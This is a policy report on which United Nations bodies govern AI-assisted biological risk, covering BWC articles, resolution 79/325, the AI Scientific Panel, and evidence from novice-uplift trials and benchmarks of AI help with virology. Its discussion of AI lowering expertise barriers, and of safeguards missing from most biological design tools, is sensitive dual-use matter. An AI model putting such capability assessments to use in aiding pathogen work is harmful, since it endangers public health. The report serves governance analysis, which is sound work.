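# Who governs AI and engineered biological risks in the United Nations system

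## What is a mandate, and how do AI and engineered pathogens come to share a risk?

No single United Nations body is in charge of artificial intelligence (AI) or of engineered pathogens, which are disease-causing organisms whose genetic material someone has deliberately designed or altered. The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with outbreaks. The countries that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) meet to discuss biological weapons, the Security Council can act on threats to peace, and the General Assembly has recently set up bodies to study and discuss AI. These arrangements developed separately over some eighty years. AI now connects them because software can help with several steps in designing and making a biological agent. Each body may respond only in ways its member states have authorised.

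### Where mandates come from

A mandate is the legal or political authority under which an international body acts. Global Issues' *UN80* (2026), a news report on the UN's current reform programme, describes mandates as the decisions by which member states guide the organisation's work. UN staff cannot write their own mandates, which are "the property and responsibility of Member States", according to the UN's *Mandate implementation review* (2025).

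States grant mandates mainly through treaties, agency constitutions and resolutions. The BWC, a treaty in force since 1975, bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling of biological weapons, and it had 188 parties in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025). WHO's constitution, which took effect in 1948 and is itself a treaty, makes the agency the directing and coordinating authority on international health work. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025, and the panel has since issued a *Preliminary Report*.

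Resolutions are by far the most common source of mandates. The UN counts more than 40,000 resolutions since 1946 that contain them, and mandates seldom expire. Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025) reports that more than 85 per cent have no provision for review or termination. Several UN entities also cite the same mandates to justify separate programmes and budgets. When a new subject like AI comes up, old tasks have therefore accumulated and more than one office can already claim responsibility.

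### Who can bind states, and who can only recommend

The Charter, the UN's founding treaty, establishes six principal organs, of which the Security Council and the General Assembly matter most here. The Security Council has only fifteen members, but its decisions bind every UN member state. In 2004 it used that power in Resolution 1540 to require all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The General Assembly includes all 193 member states but can mostly only make recommendations. It does control the UN's budget, and it can create new UN bodies through resolutions that don't bind governments.

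Specialised agencies such as WHO, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO are outside that structure. Each has its own treaty, members and budget, and is linked to the UN by an agreement. Much of what they issue is advice, but WHO's assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member state that does not opt out within a set period. It used this power to adopt the International Health Regulations (IHR), the rules on detecting, reporting and responding to public health events.

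A treaty like the BWC binds only its states parties, the countries that have accepted it. They act through conferences and working groups. The BWC has no agency of its own, only a small Implementation Support Unit within the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which is part of the UN Secretariat. Such offices prepare meetings, help governments and write papers, but have no authority over any state. Outsiders easily confuse these types of body because they often work side by side. In August 2026, for instance, the support unit and UNIDIR, a UN research institute, held two dialogues on science and technology alongside a session of the BWC's working group (UNIDIR, 2026). The two bodies could inform the delegates, but only governments can change what the treaty requires of them.

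Voting rules matter nearly as much as formal powers. The General Assembly settles most questions by simple majority and important ones by two thirds, so a handful of opponents cannot stop it. On 31 March 2026, for example, it adopted a resolution on mandate review by 168 votes to 4, as Global Issues reports. It also adopts many texts without a vote, as its disarmament committee did with a BWC resolution in November 2024, according to the UN. A Security Council decision needs nine votes, and on anything beyond procedure, a "no" from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States is a veto that defeats it. BWC meetings decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects, which in effect gives every participating government a veto. In 2022, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), states could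 not agree on how to record allegations that some of them were doing weapons-related research, so the final document left out the article-by-article review of the treaty. They did agree to set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. This was a success by the standards of the time, since the equivalent conferences on nuclear weapons in 2022 and chemical weapons in 2023 ended with no agreed final document.

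### Three origins of an outbreak

An outbreak can begin naturally, when a microbe jumps from animals to people; accidentally, when one escapes from a laboratory; or deliberately, when someone releases one. UNODA uses the word "biorisks" for all three. Biosafety means preventing accidental release, and biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse.

Measures against accidents and deliberate misuse overlap in practice. In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026), Sudarshan and Hersman point out that tracking dangerous materials hinders theft and makes accidents less likely, while safety training and the reporting of near misses tend to expose unauthorised work. They argue that studies of AI have focused too heavily on malicious use. If AI leads more people to attempt more ambitious experiments, some in poorly equipped laboratories or at home, accidents may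 rise without anyone intending harm. This is a forecast, not yet a measured effect, but it matters for mandates because a weapons treaty does little to prevent accidents.

Much of this research is dual-use, meaning that scientists do it for beneficial ends but others could use the results to cause harm. In August 2026, *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings* (McPhillips, 2026) reported on a study in which researchers used an AI program to generate viral genomes unlike any known in nature. The viruses attack bacteria, not people. *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* (Kovac, 2026) explains that the viruses might lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections, but that some scientists fear misuse of the technique.

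The novelty of the viruses is disputed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026), who has some academic background in these viruses, compares the work to training a language model on thousands of poems, including 134 copies of one famous ballad, then giving it the ballad's opening line and admiring the poem it writes. On this view, the model produced variations on a virus it had effectively memorised, so the experiment would be weak evidence that AI can invent pathogens. Eukaryote still wants such research to stop.

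### How AI bears on biological risk

The virus study used a biological design tool, which is a model trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, to predict or propose biological structures. By contrast, general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, can explain, plan and troubleshoot across many subjects. They become agents when developers let them operate other software and carry out long tasks. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, warns that general-purpose systems and biological tools may create greater risks together than either does alone. Design tools have so far required expert users, and an agent might supply that expertise.

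In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven leading models. Many of the models picked a suitable tool about 80 per cent of the time when the question was plain, but all of them did worse when it was set in a realistic scenario. They could run the two tools in the trial, but few did so with full consistency, and the commercial models often refused. More than 1,100 such tools have come out since 2019. A survey of 375 of them, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent. That report, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also cites a finding that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that most of those are fully open source.

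The evidence on general-purpose models starts with test scores. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, and the biosecurity group SecureBio has since tested a pre-release model that outscored every expert in the comparison. However, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the test questions are no longer very informative, although they find recent gains concentrated in the hard tasks theoretically linked to real-world risk.

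A model that passes an exam may still be of little use to a beginner, so researchers have turned to "uplift" trials, which compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The effect is large on computer-based problems. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline.

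A laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) produced a different result. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without language models for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the developers' safety filters were off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

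This result does not prove that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a bit more than a doubling. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps before they failed.

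| Trial | Setting | Main result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Problems on a computer | Novices with AI 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core sequence | No significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled afterwards | The same laboratory | Success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely with AI | 0.74 to 2.62 |

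*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the advantage disappeared at the bench partly because the models gave wrong advice. A common explanation had been tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing. At one planning step that needed no manual skill, the original analysis had counted 56 of 60 participants in the AI group as correct, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded, which suggests that manual skill was not an impassable barrier. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) concludes that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor safeguard.

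The trial is still the best public evidence on how well beginners can do hands-on laboratory work, but it tested models that are now well over a year old. It also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, which a real attacker could not count on. These limitations bias the results in opposite directions, by unknown amounts. Newer trials will probably also be late, because in-depth studies often do not fit into companies' release schedules, according to one of the trial's authors in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026).

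Trained scientists may also warrant closer watching than novices. In September 2026, Anthropic announced five cases in which it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The company's wording leaves open whether any of these scientists intended harm, which is often the hardest thing to establish in dual-use research.

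In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models, although OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence of danger but could not rule it out. Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) reports that methods and baselines differ between companies, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes many of the tests as too opaque to assess.

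### One chain of events, several branches of law

The *International AI Safety Report* warns that directly studying how much AI helps people make a biological weapon might inadvertently breach the BWC. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, which give less certain results.

The legal difficulty grows as a project moves from using AI to causing illness. Suppose someone consults a chatbot, designs an organism with a free tool, makes it in a laboratory and releases it. That person sees one project, but different rules apply at different stages. The chatbot falls under AI governance, where international commitments are recent and few are binding. The laboratory falls under national biosafety rules, which WHO can influence through guidance. Once people fall ill, the IHR apply, whatever the cause. Under the BWC, the same organism may be lawful vaccine research or a prohibited weapon, depending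 on its purpose, and the governments that must judge that purpose may have only the makers' account to rely on.

The earliest evidence of purpose may well be in a company's chat logs. Anthropic found its five cases there and acted voluntarily; Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, complains that no legal guardrails backed the decision. The BWC's states parties hold the international mandate that companies lack, but they do not routinely see these conversations. The UN has tried to coordinate the later stages. In August 2020 the Secretary-General created a BioRisk Working Group, led jointly by UNODA and WHO, to coordinate the UN system's response to natural, accidental and deliberate events. The group runs exercises, exchanges staff and refines emergency procedures, but UNODA's description of its work does not mention AI.

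## Which United Nations bodies govern AI, and what do their mandates leave out?

No UN body regulates AI. Several agencies publish voluntary standards or advice on it, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the technology and an annual conference to discuss it. The Assembly limited both to civilian AI. Diplomats discuss military AI in separate disarmament talks, which have their own rules. It is not obvious which group of diplomats would be responsible if someone used a commercial chatbot, a civilian product, to help make a pathogen as a weapon.

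### The agencies that were there first

Most UN work on AI grew out of agencies' older responsibilities. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, and in 2022 its members adopted a resolution on AI that kept the agency's AI work within that field. Engineers from ITU and industry write technical standards, and the agency has run the AI for Good summit since 2017.

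The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Governments must report on what they have done in response to a UNESCO recommendation, but they can choose to do very little.

The UN human rights office can appeal to treaties that bind governments, but it cannot enforce them. With companies, it relies mainly on the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, firms should identify and address harm that their products may cause. A deadly pathogen would count as harm, but the office's AI work has focused on privacy, discrimination and surveillance.

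The newest of these bodies is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), a part of the UN Secretariat that replaced the Secretary-General's technology envoy in January 2025. It supports the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024.

| Body | Main instrument on AI | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | Resolution 214 (2022) and technical standards | Voluntary unless a country writes a standard into its law |
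| UNESCO | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Not binding, but members report on progress |
| Human rights office | Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) | Not binding, though human rights treaties are |
| ODET | Global Digital Compact (2024) | Political commitment |

In 2023 the Secretary-General convened the UN AI Advisory Body, a temporary group of experts, to study how such efforts fitted together. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found "a global governance deficit with respect to AI" and described the existing norms and institutions as a patchwork full of gaps. Part of the problem was within the UN, where several entities dealt with some aspect of AI, but their mandates were so specific that none covered the subject comprehensively.

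For example, none of the four bodies in the table is responsible for finding out whether a new AI model could help someone make a pathogen. An engineer can use an ITU standard to make two systems work together, and a ministry can use the UNESCO text to draft a national policy, but neither document assigns that task. The disarmament and health bodies have expertise in pathogens, but their mandates were written before such models existed.

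The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel, a global policy dialogue, and an AI office in the Secretariat. Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, then spent most of a year negotiating the details.

### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly set out those details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies. It adopted the four-page resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. Most of what the UN can now do about civilian AI depends on the resolution's wording.

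The first paragraph of the Assembly's resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. Their task is to issue scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", through one summary report a year and shorter thematic briefs on subjects they think necessary. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution does not empower them to test a model, commission an experiment or demand a company's internal results.

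The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may therefore tell governments that a certain type of model makes beginners better at planning laboratory work, if the research supports it, but it may not tell them to license such models. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel states that it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

Several provisions protect the AI Panel's independence. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so after appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. After an open call, the Secretary-General proposes a list of candidates and the General Assembly appoints them. Neither governments nor UN officials approve the panel's findings. By contrast, governments approve the summaries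 of the UN's climate panel line by line before publication. That procedure is slow and tends to soften the language, but it produces a text that governments have already accepted. The AI Panel can write faster and more freely, but any government can ignore its findings.

The Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution. It meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and is open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Its listed topics are:

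- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and build AI
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models.

Biological risk is not on the list, although it would fit under the first topic, and also under the last because anyone can download and alter an open model. The Assembly framed the list around development, with the stated aim of helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets on poverty, health and similar matters) and narrowing digital divides. Members probably would not have agreed on the list without this framing, because developing countries are a large majority of the membership and many of them worry more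 about being left out of AI than about its misuse.

Each Dialogue ends with a summary by its two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Governments do not negotiate this text, so it does not commit them to anything. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

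Other UN organisations gain no new authority. The Assembly encouraged them to consider the work of the Panel and the Dialogue only in connection with building countries' capacity, and "within their respective mandates and resources". It gave nobody the power to coordinate them. It also told the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", and invited governments, foundations and companies to make voluntary contributions. The UN must publish these contributions. The Panel had help with its first report from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor.

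The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Most UN mandates have no such provision. The resolution doesn't require a decision and sets no expiry date, so it's unclear what would happen if the Assembly didn't reach one. The current members' terms run until February 2029 in any case.

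The most important limit for biological weapons is in the preamble, where governments recorded that the resolution and the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". They did not define that term. A preamble usually guides the reading of a resolution and creates no separate duties, so a lawyer might argue that the limit is not strictly binding. The Panel has not made that argument and treats the exclusion as explicit.

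### The vote on the Panel's members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. When the Secretary-General's list reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

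Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but abstained over the Russian nominee, citing links to Russian institutions that included a state-owned bank. The United States objected to the Panel and the Dialogue altogether, and its representative called them "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, reports that she also said AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". She wanted the organisation to keep to its core missions, which she listed as peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance.

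The charge of dictating does not fit resolution 79/325 well, because the panel may not prescribe policy and the conference takes no decisions, so neither can regulate AI. A more careful objection would be that scientific reports shape later rules, so a government that expects to dislike those rules has reason to resist early. Washington had not always taken this view. In March 2024 it led the Assembly's first resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which passed without a vote and which the preamble of resolution 79/325 recalls.

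The American list of core missions also conflicts somewhat with the division of labour that governments had agreed. Preventing biological attack plainly belongs to peace and security, so if the UN followed the American advice and dropped everything about AI except its security aspects, AI and pathogens would be among the first topics it kept. But the Panel is not allowed to examine those security aspects fully.

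No state has a veto in the Assembly, so American opposition could not stop the appointments. It could still matter in practice, because the Panel needs information held mostly by American companies and cannot compel them to share it. According to the Panel, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and private firms produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. Companies may cooperate whatever their government thinks, and two American academics sit on the Panel.

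### What the Panel has written about biology

The panel's members first met in March 2026 and had a preliminary report ready about three months later. They elected the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio as Co-Chairs. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two assessments share a prominent author and some of their evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered topics from crop forecasts to children's toys in about forty pages, with only a few sentences on biological misuse.

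Those sentences all concern how AI might help people cause biological harm. In the summary, the Panel includes biotechnology among the fields in which AI may allow "novice private actors" to do harm. In a discussion of security, it says that advanced models may help private actors in "the proliferation of biological or other threats". Its fullest statement is in a discussion of gaps in the evidence, where it writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold for developing and deploying bioengineered agents", but that the actual extent of the risk, and the conditions under which someone might cause a pandemic on purpose, "remain poorly understood".

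The first half of that statement is stronger than the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports. The Panel may well turn out to be right about the trend, given the results on computer-based problems and the progress of models since. But its preliminary report does not mention that the two kinds of study disagree.

The second half shows a weakness in the mandate. If the extent of the risk is poorly understood, better trials are needed, but the Panel can only summarise trials that others have run. Elsewhere in the report, its members describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late to use it. They also note that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. On biology, the Panel faces the same two problems as the governments it advises.

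Hacking received far more attention, with a case study more than a page long and figures on how many software flaws a recent model had found. One reason may be that companies had published those figures. A developer can publicly show that its model finds flaws in a web browser and then help repair them, but it cannot safely give a comparable demonstration with a virus.

The choice of rapporteurs may also matter. The UN staff who served in that role came from ITU, UNESCO, the human rights office, the UN's industrial development agency and the Department of Peace Operations. None came from WHO or UNODA, which jointly lead the UN's BioRisk Working Group, although the Panel can consult both informally.

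The Panel could also write a thematic brief on biology without permission. In July it gave examples of possible subjects, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, space, quantum technology, legal systems and financial markets. Biology was not among them, but the Panel said the list was open. By November it had begun to publish briefs.

### The first Global Dialogue

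The Panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting was well attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers. The Panel had cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took no part in major discussions of AI governance, so the presence of 163 delegations was a real change.

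The resulting Co-Chairs' summary came out in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the Co-Chairs thought participants broadly agreed: AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity; divides in computing power, data and skills persist and need investment; human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout a system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone. The four points do not include biological misuse or any other specific danger from advanced models, except harm to children.

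Delegates may still have raised the subject during the session of almost three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, where it would have fitted the agenda. But a Co-Chairs' summary lists what many delegations can accept, so a topic that interests a few well-resourced governments is unlikely to appear in it. Even on broader questions, the Co-Chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes.

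The next meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the President of the Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea to chair it. The "common understandings" from these consultations will go to the review of the Compact in September 2027, which makes the consultations the best opportunity in the civilian track for a government that wants biological risk on the agenda. Because they aim at agreement, a few determined opponents could probably keep a disputed subject out.

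The UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres used the opening speech to call for worldwide controls on AI and warn that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield. He was free to raise military uses, but the delegates had no mandate to take them up because their discussions were limited to civilian AI.

### The military track

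Governments have two main places to discuss military AI, besides occasional debates in the Security Council. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain as a whole, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military uses of AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, especially on uses other than autonomous weapons. A year later the Assembly adopted another resolution providing for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026, which let governments compare positions but don't produce rules.

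The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, are older and more formal. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2017. In 2023 the treaty's members told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to their review conference in November 2026. They left open whether the agreement should be binding.

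The group works by consensus, so a single military power can hold it up. Partly out of frustration, supporters of a ban have gone to the Assembly, where they can win votes. In December 2024, the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that led to further consultations in New York. Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but as of early December 2026 none is in force. The review conference could not have changed that by now, because a new protocol to the CCW would take effect only six months after twenty states had accepted it.

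Neither the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) nor General Assembly resolution 79/239 was designed with disease in mind. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, which exclude nuclear, chemical and biological ones, so an AI system that designs pathogens is outside it even if an army owns the system. Resolution 79/239 is wider, and a delegation could raise an army's use of AI in biology under it. But most of the debate has been about choosing targets, commanding forces and keeping humans responsible for decisions to kill.

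### A civilian model in a deliberate attack

Deliberate biological misuse of a civilian AI model may belong to the civilian track, the military track or neither, depending on who does it. The identity of those responsible is often the last fact to be established.

Suppose first that the user belongs to an extremist group with no ties to any government, the model is a commercial product, and no armed force is involved. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI evidently considers this part of its civilian mandate, since it lists malicious use of biological technologies "by non-State actors" among the gaps it would like filled. The panel may review the research, publish a brief and present it to the Global Dialogue, and governments may then discuss it, but the civilian track has no further powers.

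The Panel considers the malicious use of biological technologies to be outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain", which rules out the case of a user who works in an army's weapons laboratory. The informal exchanges on military AI could take up that case, but the CCW could not. The BWC would prohibit the weapon itself, but different experts discuss that treaty in separate meetings.

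The most troublesome cases would fall between clearly civilian and clearly military work. A civilian institute may take money from a defence ministry and describe its work as vaccine research. A government may secretly pay a private group to do work that its own scientists cannot be seen doing. The Assembly's phrase in the preamble, "artificial intelligence for military purposes", suggests that purpose is the deciding factor. But investigators establish purpose after the event, if at all, and the Panel has to decide beforehand what it may study.

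The Panel could sensibly get around this by assessing what civilian models can do and leaving the question of who uses them to others. Whether a model can correct a beginner's mistakes in a laboratory procedure does not depend on whether a student, a terrorist or a soldier is asking. Read this way, the non-military limit would exclude military programmes and systems, but very little of the evidence on commercial chatbots. The resolution's wording allows this reading, and the Panel's interest in non-state actors supports it.

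A government that disliked the subject could argue that measuring a model's usefulness for making weapons is inherently a military matter. The argument is weak, because police and health ministries also need this information, but it might still deter the Panel. The Assembly can reconsider the Panel's future in less than a year, and the Panel's forty scientists have a long list of uncontroversial topics they may prefer to write about.

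The civilian track can probably study the risk from non-state users, and the military track can discuss some state uses. Neither gives anyone authority to investigate a suspicious user, to require a developer to report one, or to make a company withdraw a model. When Anthropic blocked five scientists in 2026, neither track required it to tell the UN. The developer of an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own machines, might not know of any suspicious users to report. The Panel notes that developers cannot monitor how people use these models after release, and rates their ability to prevent misuse as "almost none".

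## What does the Biological Weapons Convention forbid, and does it reach AI?

The BWC covers both civilian and military work, whereas the UN deals with civilian and military AI separately. States that join the treaty promise never to make biological weapons and to stop anyone on their territory from making them. The ban therefore covers a pathogen that someone engineers to cause harm, whatever software they used. The treaty is less clear about the software itself. It dates from 1972 and doesn't mention computers or data, so lawyers have to infer from its general wording whether a government may let a company release a model that helps people design pathogens.

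Nearly every country has joined the convention. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* gives the current total as 189 states parties, plus four states that have signed but not ratified. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

### The ban and the promises around it

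Article I bans states parties from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents or toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means disease-preventing, as vaccines are). It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Lawyers call the test for agents the general-purpose criterion because it depends on type, quantity and purpose rather than on a list of named diseases.

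The other operative articles commit states to preventing, reporting and responding to violations, and to sharing the benefits of biology.

| Article | What a state party undertakes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| III | Not to transfer banned items to anyone, or help others to acquire them | Each state runs its own export controls |
| IV | To prohibit and prevent the banned activities at home | Each state decides which measures are necessary |
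| V | To consult other parties when a problem arises | Nobody rules on who is right |
| VI | To cooperate if the Security Council investigates a complaint, which any party may lodge | A permanent member can veto an investigation |
| VII | To help a party that a violation has endangered | The duty depends on a Security Council decision |
| X | To exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes | No agreed measure of how much is enough |

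The treaty has no inspectors, so a state that suspects another must rely on Articles V and VI. In 2022, Russia became the first state to use Article VI, with allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. Help under Article VII could be slow in an emergency because the UN Security Council must first decide that a violation has put a state in danger. At the Seventh Review Conference in 2011, the states parties noted that they could send urgent help while the Council was still considering the matter.

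Article X is important to many governments, although it comes near the end of the convention. In *BWC Article X* (2025), Shearer, Vahey and colleagues trace it to a draft that the Soviet bloc submitted in 1971, and describe it as an added incentive to join for countries that had never wanted biological weapons. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela now argue that sanctions and other trade restrictions, especially American ones, violate the article. The states they accuse reply that they do not restrict legitimate trade. Any attempt to limit the spread of biological AI models through the BWC would probably renew this dispute.

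### The 1925 Geneva Protocol

Article I does not list "use" among the banned activities. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. The legal scholar Barry de Vries explains in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) that the BWC's negotiators were reluctant to create a parallel ban, especially as the Protocol also covered chemical weapons.

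The Protocol on its own was a weak barrier. It let states develop and stockpile biological weapons, and many governments joined with reservations that in effect reduced it to a promise not to use these weapons first. It also applied only to armed conflicts between states, so it did not cover peacetime sabotage or most terrorism.

Under the BWC, a state can't lawfully keep biological weapons for retaliation, because it may never possess them. Article VIII preserves states' obligations under the Geneva Protocol, and the parties agreed at the Seventh BWC Review Conference that reservations to the Protocol allowing retaliation were "totally incompatible" with the ban. They also reaffirmed that any hostile use of biological weapons by a state party is effectively a violation of Article I. Iran has proposed adding the word "use" to Article I and to the treaty's title, but the text has not changed.

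### A pathogen on no list

Suppose a government institute uses a biological design tool to make a virus unlike any found in nature. No country's list of controlled pathogens includes it, so an official relying only on such a list would have no grounds to object.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers microbial agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes a new virus whose genome was proposed by software. In 2011 the parties confirmed that the ban extends to agents "naturally or artificially created or altered", and to their components.

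The official must then ask whether the institute has a peaceful justification. If it keeps a few vials to test a vaccine, and its staff, records and equipment fit that account, the work is lawful. If it grows far more than any vaccine trial could need, it has broken the ban, because the quantity has no justification. If its engineers are building a device to spread the virus over a city, both the device and even a few vials are illegal.

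None of this requires new law. States parties have agreed since 1986 that Article I applies to genetic engineering, and a later BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* added "any applications resulting from genome studies". By the same reasoning, the treaty covers the bacteria-killing viruses that researchers generated with AI, because they are biological agents. They are lawful as long as their purpose remains peaceful.

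The quantity test is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of microbes from a single vial. Purpose is also hard to prove. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that the treaty does not ban biodefence programmes, and scientists who study a dangerous agent to defend against it may do much the same work as those who want to use it. A longer list of pathogens would not solve these problems of evidence.

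Some critics nevertheless want a new definition. According to *The INTENT Framework* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025), the core definition went largely uncontested for decades, until synthetic biology and AI began to raise the risks of dual-use research. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper for a competition run by the Initiative, argues that technology is outpacing the current definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". This is unconvincing for organisms, because the general-purpose criterion covers them however they originate. The critics have a better case about things that help people make an organism but are not themselves biological.

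### Why software may fall outside the treaty

On a literal reading, Article I covers neither a model that can suggest changes to a virus nor a dataset recording how earlier changes affected other viruses. A file of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, is not a microbe or a toxin. Nor is it a component of one, unless "component" includes information, and the 2011 understanding does not suggest that it does. The ban on equipment doesn't fit well either, because it concerns things designed to use an agent for hostile purposes, such as a sprayer. A design tool helps to create the agent, and its developers usually intend it for medical use.

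Article III raises the same difficulty because its ban on transfers covers only the items in Article I. If a dataset is neither an agent nor a weapon, emailing it abroad does not violate the ban.

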